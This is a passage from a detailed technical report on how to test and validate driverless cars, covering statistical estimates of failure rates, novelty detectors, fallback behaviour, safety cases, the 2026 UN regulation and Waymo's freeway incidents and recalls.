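The rule of three would require 30,000 closures for the same claim. The conservative method requires about 32,700 if prior confidence is 50% and about 57,100 if it is 10%, so it reduces testing only when the evaluator starts with fairly strong confidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, and the engineering goal is to be 100 times safer. Supporting the claim takes 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence in that goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

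No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the evaluator has stated no reason to believe in lower failure rates. The method also requires much more driving once failures occur. With 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that RAND's approach would support after about 5 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal. This is because, in the worst case, a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so each death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

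The result therefore depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. Such a record may exist for a simple monitor that stops the car, but probably not for a learned network that interprets rows of cones. Without one, 90% confidence that a new car is 100 times safer than human drivers would be hard to defend. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn experience with earlier systems into a prior, and recommend a flat prior until a standard method exists.

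### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts failures regardless of kind. Evaluators also want to know how often the car will meet a kind of event that isn't in its records. Suppose engineers sort a fleet's 10,000 logged unusual events into kinds, and 400 of the events are each the only one of their kind. The next unusual event then has about a 400/10,000 = 4% chance of being a new kind.

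Statisticians call this the *Good–Turing estimate*, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works by treating each event in the log as if it had come last. The event would have been new at that point only if no other event was of the same kind, which is true of 400 of the 10,000.

A developer could use this estimate, calculated from its own records, to help tell which of the two cars in Koopman's heavy-tail argument it has. If there are 100 kinds of unsafe surprise, almost none of the 1,000 surprises in a billion miles will be the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, and the estimated chance is 99%.

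But the estimate depends on how engineers define a kind of event. If 300 of the 400 one-off events are lane closures with different layouts, combining them into one kind leaves 100 one-off events and lowers the estimate to 1%. Recording the gap in the cones to the nearest centimetre would make almost every closure its own kind and raise the estimate. A sensible rule is to treat two events as different kinds only if the car should respond to them differently, and to decide which events differ before counting.

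The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 4% could consist of odd-looking vehicles that the car handles correctly, or it could include a police traffic break. It doesn't measure the number of unseen kinds either, since a few hundred or 100,000 could make up the same 4%. The log may also be incomplete, because a car that mistakes a gap in the cones for an open lane may not record anything unusual.

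The calculation also assumes that future events come from the same mixture of places and conditions as the logged ones. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Hauer and colleagues, who calculate the chance that a set of recorded drives still lacks a type of scenario. They found no agreed threshold for how complete a set has to be.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than failures. *Extreme value theory* uses the most extreme values in a record to estimate the chance of still more extreme ones, such as a flood higher than any yet measured. For the closed lane, the measurement is the margin before the first cone, and a margin below zero is a failure.

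Suppose that in a million closures the car never enters the lane, but in 100 of them its margin is less than 10 metres. Call the amount by which each of these falls below 10 metres its shortfall, and let the average be 2.2 metres. A failure requires a shortfall of more than 10. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions and with a low enough threshold, the probability of a shortfall greater than *y* is approximately

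(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the probabilities fall. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ). With the average shortfall held at 2.2 metres, the estimated failure rate changes with ξ as follows:

| ξ | Estimated rate of entering the closed lane |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 450,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 940,000 |
| −0.2 | 1 in 12 million |
| −0.3 | Never |

With 100 near misses, an evaluator can estimate ξ only to within about 0.2 in either direction. If the best estimate is zero, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere in the first three rows. That range is still useful, because the rule of three, applied to the same million closures, can only put the rate below about one in 330,000. But reporting just the middle figure would greatly overstate how precisely the rate is known.

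Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and colleagues, who predicted collision rates from near misses in ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a test that counts collisions. However, they varied considerably with the measure of danger and other choices in the analysis.

The extrapolation works only when failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. Like splitting, it would miss the failures of a car that follows old paint into the closed lane on wet nights but merges comfortably on all others. Even when near misses and failures share a cause, the car's behaviour can change near the limit, for example if it brakes hard once its margin falls below five metres. The shortfalls would then cluster just short of that point, and the formula could make the remaining failures look impossible.

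Before trusting the extrapolation, evaluators can fit the formula to half the near misses and check it against the other half. They can also repeat the estimate with different thresholds, and they should examine what caused the near misses. If 90 of the 100 came from late merges in heavy traffic, the estimate mainly reflects the risk from late merges.

### What passing a set of scenarios shows

Developers often prefer testing in chosen scenarios to long drives because it lets them concentrate on dangerous situations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice lacks a statistical basis and identifies four open questions: when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving, and how simulator inaccuracies affect the result.

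One proposal is to measure the probability of failure per scenario, for scenarios drawn at their natural frequencies. If testers divide driving into kinds of scenario, they can calculate the overall probability by multiplying how common each kind is by how often the car fails in it, then adding the results. Current practice falls short when developers report only a pass rate for each kind, because the calculation also requires how common each kind is.

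The paper also compares how well the two approaches find faults, and the answer depends on where the fault lies. Take 100,000 tests and a single fault that causes one failure per 100,000 scenarios in natural driving. Tests drawn at natural frequencies have a 63% chance of finding it, whatever kind of scenario contains it. A developer that instead divides the tests equally among 1,000 kinds runs 100 of each:

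| Where the fault lies | Share of driving | Failure rate there | Chance that natural tests find it | Chance that equal tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged rows of cones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Following another car | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

Testing only dangerous scenarios could miss a serious fault that appears in everyday driving. Testers can also err by spending their budget on faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those faults would barely change the overall failure rate, although a rare fault in a vehicle could still deserve priority if it could kill someone.

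One proposed check for a simulator is whether its failure rate differs from the real-world rate by less than a stated amount, with a stated confidence. In one example, 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios give a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios give 2.25%. The check requires 95% confidence that the difference is below two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails. A hypothetical improved version, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, passes.

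The paper acknowledges that this works poorly for rare failures. If the true rate is one in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator that can never produce a failure would then match the road results perfectly. The paper presents its models as a proof of concept and suggests combining test results with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development. So far, its criticism of current practice is more convincing than its remedy, partly because the remedy also needs the natural frequencies, which nobody knows exactly.

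### What ISO 21448 requires

Under ISO 21448, the developer sets acceptance criteria for residual risk, which may reflect legal requirements, and must show that the system meets them. Clause 11 applies this requirement to unknown hazardous scenarios and recommends methods such as exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. No known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users, even if the average risk is low. After release, the developer must monitor the system in the field, which can include checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

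Putze and colleagues examined the standard's binding clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy, and found that a developer may assess all the risks qualitatively. The statistical methods are in Annex C, which offers guidance but is not binding. Its main formula generalizes the rule of three to any confidence level. The standard sets no minimum confidence, and Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%. Raising that to 99% makes the test about four times as long.

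Annex C also shows how to shorten a test by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm. Suppose the acceptable rate of serious injuries from closed-lane entries is one per 100 million miles. Suppose also that a worker is present in one in five entries, that nobody can avoid the collision in one in ten of those cases, and that half of those collisions cause serious injury. Then one entry in 100 leads to serious injury, so the acceptable rate of entries is one per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the developer needs 3 million miles without an entry, instead of 300 million without a serious injury.

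The saving comes entirely from the three assumed fractions. Putze and colleagues point out that these values depend on the system, though Annex C treats them as known from field data. A car that drives on freeways more often will meet more freeway workers, and one that enters closed lanes at higher speed will leave them less time to escape. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although another, such as braking too late, could injure the same worker. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. The sum corrects the arithmetic but leaves out combinations that nobody has identified.

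### After a software update or in a new city

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A developer that changes the software or enters another city has to decide how much of the old record still counts. In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case by asking how confident the evaluator is that the new version, or the same car in the new city, is no worse than before. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. Making the same claim for the new version takes the following number of further miles without a death:

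| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of just 1%, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original mileage. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more miles than the old version did from the start, because the two calculations begin with different beliefs. The calculation for the old version assumed 90% prior confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the one for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old. If the evaluator can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, starting again takes only 69 million miles.

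An evaluator who counts none of the miles driven by earlier versions has very little data on each update. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and changes its software every week covers about 4 million miles with each version. By RAND's 2013 figure, 4 million miles without an injury is just enough to show that a version injures people no more often than human drivers do. It is less than 2% of the miles needed to show the same for deaths.

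Developers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common industry practice but note that changes to the sensors or their mounting can make the recordings unrepresentative. For the closed lane, the team could replay every recorded closure. The software's decisions have no effect in a replay, so the team could then drive each new version past staged rows of damaged cones. By the rule of three, 300 independent passes without a failure would show with about 95% confidence that the version's failure rate on such rows is at most 1%. In a new city, the team would also need to find out how crews there set out their cones.

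## Testing how the system recognises and handles unfamiliar situations

In the invented fleet log, about one in 25 new unusual events would be of a kind the fleet had never encountered. Scripted scenarios cannot cover those events, so testers also need to measure whether the system detects that a situation is unfamiliar, how much time it then has left to respond, and whether its fallback leaves people safe.

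### Ways to detect an unfamiliar input

Most detectors score each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is the input's distance from the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for how much each number normally varies. If brightness typically varies by 20 units and cone spacing by one metre, a scene that differs from the training data by 20 units and three metres is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 away, provided the two vary independently. Distance works poorly when a new object shares its texture or shape with familiar ones, which Hodge and colleagues call a feature gap.

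Another score is the disagreement among several networks trained separately for the same task. They should give similar answers where the training data constrained them, but elsewhere one might rate a lane as 97% likely to be open and another as 15%. However, networks that learned from the same recordings can agree on a wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues consider this method good enough for checking a model before release, but not for most safety-critical uses on the road.

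A third approach trains a network to compress ordinary images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The network should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. Small differences are hard to detect with this method too. A missing cone might change 800 of an image's two million pixels, which barely affects the average error.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could in principle recognise familiar objects in a strange arrangement, but results so far are mixed. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) found that prompted models often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms, and that the large commercial ones were too slow for real-time use. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) reports a small model that, when asked one way, flagged every frame, normal or abnormal. When asked what the car should do, it mentioned an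 anomaly in 63.6% of the abnormal frames and 81.2% of the normal ones.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, got better results by asking about the car's behaviour. Their monitor watches video that ends 2.5 seconds before the outcome and predicts what the scene requires. It then compares that prediction with how the car actually moved. On 235 generated clips, the reported rates work out as follows:

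| | Predict, then compare | Judge the video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions caught, out of 110 | 85 | 59 |
| False alarms, out of 125 | 15 | 9 |

The two-stage monitor caught many more wrong actions, but it still missed 25 and raised more false alarms. The clips were synthetic, so its performance on real video could differ.

### Testing the detector

Testers should hold out whole kinds of situation rather than split recorded images at random, because a random split can put frames from the same lane closure in both the training set and the test set, making the detector look better than it is. For example, they would remove every lane closure from the data used to train the detector and set its threshold, then test it on closures. They would repeat this with floods, school buses and so on. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors trained on known unusual examples may do poorly on new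 ones, and that measured performance depends heavily on which unusual examples the testers choose. The held-out kinds should therefore include some that closely resemble ordinary driving, which are the hardest to detect.

The number of kinds of unfamiliar situation in the test limits what it can show. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a detector would have to catch 59 kinds out of 59 for the test to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of them. Adejumo and colleagues' clips came from 15 families of scenario, so even a perfect record would show, with the same confidence, only that the detector catches at least about 82% of kinds. Both figures assume that future unfamiliar situations resemble the held-out ones, which nobody can guarantee.

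Because unfamiliar situations are often harmless, testers also need to score how the car responds to them. They can run the same scenarios with the detector on and off, then count the hazards it prevented and the hazards it created, such as braking sharply for a harmless ice cream truck.

An alarm helps only if it comes early enough. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formula for the distance a vehicle needs to stop:

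*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, τ the delay before braking begins and *a* the braking rate. Although Or heads a company in this field, the formula is standard physics. The delay can be long. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model check scenes up to twice a second, with each check taking about half a second. If a hazard appears just after one check begins, the car may wait half a second for the next check and another half for its result. At 65 mph, the car travels 29 metres in that second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared adds 60 metres, and a five-metre margin brings the total to 94 metres, or 3.2 seconds of travel at the initial speed.

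A warning based on video that ends 2.5 seconds before the car reaches the cones would therefore come too late for a full stop. If processing took half a second, the car would still be going about 12 mph when it reached them. That is far better than 65 mph, so testers should record the car's speed at the hazard as well as whether it stopped.

Evaluators should also test the exact version of the detector that will run in the car. Runwal and colleagues made their model about 50 times faster, partly by storing its parameters less precisely. With a different reduced-precision setting, the share of anomalies it caught fell sharply to 10.6%.

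### False alarms

Suppose dangerous novelty occurs in one minute of driving in 100,000. A detector catches 95% of it and raises a false alarm in 1% of other minutes. In 100,000 minutes there will be about 1,000 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In general, if π is the share of dangerous minutes, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

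π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet about six dangerous minutes a day. The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| Minutes with a false alarm | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 6 | About half |

A detector with a low false-alarm rate on single images can still give frequent false alarms in operation. A detector that checks twice a second makes 120 checks a minute. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of minutes would contain at least one. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it would add a second of delay and do little about false alarms with a persistent cause, such as a dirty lens.

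Test sets can also make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary driving. Nearly half of Adejumo and colleagues' clips showed a wrong action, so most of their monitor's alarms were real. If its 12% false-alarm rate applied to each minute of ordinary driving, only about one alarm in 15,500 would be real.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the car responds to them. Slowing from 65 to 55 mph adds a few seconds to the trip. Stopping in a freeway lane is itself hazardous, so a detector that is wrong a thousand times for each time it is right could easily do more harm than good. A sensible design slows the car at a low threshold and stops it only at a much higher one. The evaluator then needs separate figures for each response.

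### Testing the fallback

Autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure, Koopman told Fortune (2025), but whether that is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. On the approach to the closed lane, the police car occupies the shoulder, and stopping in the right-hand lane would leave the vehicle in front of fast traffic. Merging left and continuing slowly might be safer.

Testers can trigger the car's fallback at random moments during ordinary simulated drives, then repeat a sample of these runs on a test track. For each run, they record where the car ended up, how long it took to get there and how long it blocked other traffic. They should also disrupt the fallback, for example by cutting the radio link, blocking the shoulder, or having the remote operator reply late or with bad advice.

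The standard for passing a test matters as much as the number of runs. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state should include a minimum standard. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not, he says, it arguably does not belong in the class of vehicles that can drive without a person ready to take over.

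### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

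In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., some cars stood waiting at intersections, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had earlier declined to give the number.

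*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the effect on everyone else. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so taking no new passengers did not quickly clear the streets.

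CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stoppages to the loss of mobile data service, while Waymo attributes them to the backlog of requests. The backlog explanation fits the filing better, since most of the stopped cars later continued. Evaluators should still test for both faults, because extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its data connection.

### Many vehicles at once

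CBS News reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist Waymo's whole fleet. Suppose each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so together they can handle 140 a minute, and other cities use up 100. That leaves 40 a minute for a blacked-out city with 800 cars. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests and then waits *W* minutes for an answer, the requests per minute are

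800 / (10 + *W*)

This matches the capacity of 40 when *W* is ten minutes, so half the cars are standing still at any moment. The same test with 50 cars would show almost no waiting. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, as we would expect from this arithmetic.

If the 800 cars requested help only half as often, the staff could just about keep up. Waymo can now reduce requests by marking a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. The real situation is harder than the formula suggests because stopped robotaxis block each other, as Smith noticed, so some may have to move before others can.

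A fleet test can replay the demand of 20 December in simulation with more cars, fewer staff or no mobile network. It should report the longest wait, the number of blocked lanes and the time taken to clear them. SFMTA wants companies to test emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and on the road, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. A drill with real staff would also expose problems that a simulation leaves out, such as a hotline nobody answers. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

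Tests should also vary the trigger. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A software setting for power cuts would not have prevented either incident. The novelty detector could itself be a trigger if fog made it raise an alarm in every car in the city at once.

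### Recognising the situation and choosing wrongly

Even a perfect detector cannot prevent every failure, because a system can recognise a situation and still do the wrong thing, as when Waymo's cars detected flooded lanes and slowed without stopping. Testers should therefore score recognition and action separately:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the closure** | Slows and merges left | Slows, then steers through the gap |
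| **Does not recognise it** | Happens to follow a truck into the left lane | Drives through the gap at 65 mph |

A better detector would help the car that drives through at 65 mph, but not the one that slows first. The car that follows the truck passes the test by luck and could fail without a truck to follow.

To find out whether a car entered a closed lane because it failed to recognise the closure or because it chose badly, testers can bypass perception in the simulator and give the planning software the information that the lane is closed. If the car still enters, the fault is in how it chooses. An end-to-end network may have no point where testers can insert that information, but they can instead make the closure obvious, with a complete row of cones, bright signs and no old paint. If the car then merges correctly, but fails to when a cone is missing, it probably has a recognition problem.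 If it enters even when the closure is obvious, testers need to examine its choices, for example by removing the traffic on the left to see whether it was avoiding a truck.

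## Deciding on release and checking fixes in service

After testing, a safety case brings together the evidence for deciding whether the car may carry passengers on a freeway. Data from service can later overturn that decision. Waymo's freeway service went through release, failure, repair, return and a second failure in about a year.

### Building a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stays out of closed lanes". The evidence might be 5,000 simulated lane closures in which the car never entered a closed lane. The argument, which developers can easily leave out, explains why that evidence is enough. In this example, the argument would have to show that the simulator renders cones realistically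 enough to test perception and that the 5,000 layouts resemble the ones road crews set up.

A safety case for a driverless car needs more branches than one for a brake. In 2019, MISRA, a British body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, published guidelines for safety arguments that covered only ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults. In 2020, it added a structured argument for failures that occur without a fault. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) extends the work to vehicles that drive without a person ready to take over. A developer that used only the 2019 guidelines could show that the car's computer rarely fails without addressing how the car handles traffic cones.

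For the invented car, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry passengers on mapped freeways, day and night, at up to 65 mph. The part about closed lanes could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard table covers the closures that crews set up | Four analysis sessions, the last with a road-works supervisor | The supervisor was still adding many entries |
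| The car enters at most one closed lane in 10,000 | 17,300 closures without an entry | The fleet passed the same work zones repeatedly |
| Simulator results hold on the road | 50 matched runs | The simulator overstated the margin by nine metres on dangerous layouts |
| The fallback keeps workers safe if the car is unsure | Fallback runs on a test track | A police car on the shoulder leaves nowhere to stop |

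Safety engineers often call such a doubt a *defeater*. Writing doubts down is useful only if each one leads the developer to collect more evidence, restrict the car's use, or accept the doubt and give a reason. If the 17,300 closures came from only 170 work zones and the car always behaves the same way at a given zone, then by the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.8%. That is 180 times the claimed rate, so the developer would have to withdraw the claim or test at many more work zones. It would also need to do more track runs on the dangerous layouts because of the simulator's error. Until then, it could release the car on city streets only.

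The developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, which makes it easy to collect supporting results and stop there. Independent reviewers should therefore look for doubts the developer has missed, and they need the raw results as well as the finished document.

### What counts as safe enough

The main claim also needs a standard for "safe enough". Regulators and developers use three kinds:

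| Acceptance criterion | Question for the closed lane | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Would such a driver have entered? | People disagree about how well such a driver performs |
| No unreasonable risk | Should road workers have to accept the remaining danger? | It gives no threshold |
| Numerical target | Does the car enter fewer than one closed lane in 10,000? | It covers only what someone counts |

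Whether a self-driving car is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers the developer compares it with. Suppose the worst 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives equally far. The crash rate of the other 90% is then 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the average. A car whose crash rate is 70% of the average would be safer than the average driver but would crash about 26% more often than that 90%.

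Draft UN guidance leaves this choice to the manufacturer. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver, test for particular behaviours, or combine approaches. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better, but manufacturers must explain their choice and select and process any data on human drivers appropriately. This flexibility is sensible where crash data are poor, but it also means that two manufacturers could meet the same standard with cars that offer quite different levels of safety.

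A standard of no unreasonable risk can protect people whose risks are hidden in an average. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, call for documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous scenario by pointing to safe driving in other scenarios. But people can disagree about what is reasonable, and a developer under pressure may set the threshold after seeing the results.

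A numerical target is the easiest to check and the easiest to satisfy with the wrong average. In this invented comparison over 100 million miles, the human total matches RAND's injury rate for 2013:

| Operating mode | Miles | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with the driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9 million | 76 | 34 |
| Passing lane closures | 0.1 million | 1 | 5 |
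| All driving | 100 million | 77 | 39 |

The fleet injures about half as many people overall as human drivers do, but it is five times as dangerous at lane closures. If its injuries there doubled from five to ten, its total would rise only to 44, still 43% below the human figure. Passengers and other drivers gain most from the safer average, while road workers bear the extra risk.

Evaluators can avoid this by setting a limit for each important operating mode as well as for all driving. They should keep the list short, because a test with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good car would fail it in about five of 100 modes. They should first set limits for modes in which people stand close to fast traffic.

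### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two legal texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

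The rules have four main requirements:

- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs organised procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life, and auditors check them.
- **Credible test environments.** The manufacturer must show that its test facilities and simulators meet credibility criteria.
- **A safety case.** The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
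- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer must track how the system performs after release and report on it. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits learned systems, because a fixed test with one arrangement of cones would show little about others, and developers could train for it. However, the result depends more on the skill and independence of the people who review the case.

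Assessors can still run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that bases these tests on the system's features, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who works mainly from the manufacturer's documents may miss the same situations the manufacturer did, such as a damaged row of cones. Incident reports from other companies would be a useful second source of scenarios.

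Systems may not rely on modifying themselves through real-time learning, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. This rule keeps the car's software from changing itself after engineers have tested it, but does not stop a manufacturer from retraining the network offline and sending out an update.

Regulation No. 185 can take effect no earlier than about 30 January 2027, which is later than press accounts suggest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put its entry into force roughly a month away. But the text was still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. The draft counts as adopted, and enters into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. Individual countries can still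 decline to apply it.

The global template sets no such date for drivers or manufacturers in the United States. Each country must start its own process to turn the template into national rules, and a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, which may cover work zones, among other topics, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

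Some of the hardest work on Regulation No. 185 remains unfinished. The meeting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a British paper on requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper proposes work on end-to-end networks, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Another British paper considers possible requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive, a situation much like the San Francisco power cut. The guidance on applying the regulation could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation may take effect first. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating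 them as definitive validation of the technology.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped to write, also centres on a safety case and sets no pass rate. It lists topics and common oversights for developers to address, and calls for independent assessment. A reviewer using it might ask whether the safety case deals with work zones at all. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning looks more closely at how developers specify data, train a network and verify it, a process called *learning assurance*. A reviewer following this guidance would ask how many damaged rows of cones the training data needed and whether the developer had collected them. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

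### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its recall filings and the California DMV's statements give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past signs for closed freeway ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
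| May | Waymo suspends freeway rides in four metropolitan areas |
| June | It recalls 3,871 cars and updates their software |
| September | It is back on freeways and extends the service to Austin |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways |
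| November | Waymo recalls all 4,488 cars twice |

According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions for the May incidents and despite an earlier restriction. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered an active work zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to get around the police.

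Waymo tried to keep its cars away from individual closures, but that failed within three days, and it then took them off freeways entirely. This restriction is far more reliable because the locations of freeways on the map don't change. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that this was the remedy in the November recall over closed lanes, for which Waymo had no software fix yet. The other November recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice.

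In May, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because their software slowed them on flooded roads but did not always stop them. It also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas. Better flood detection alone would not have fixed the fault, since the software had already detected the water. The cause of the closed-lane events is less certain, so a good test of the fix for them would have to check both whether the software recognizes a closed lane and whether it then chooses the right action.

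Waymo responded to the DMV's order by saying that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that its service on surface streets was still operating safely, with over half a million trips a week. It said it was working with the DMV, had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

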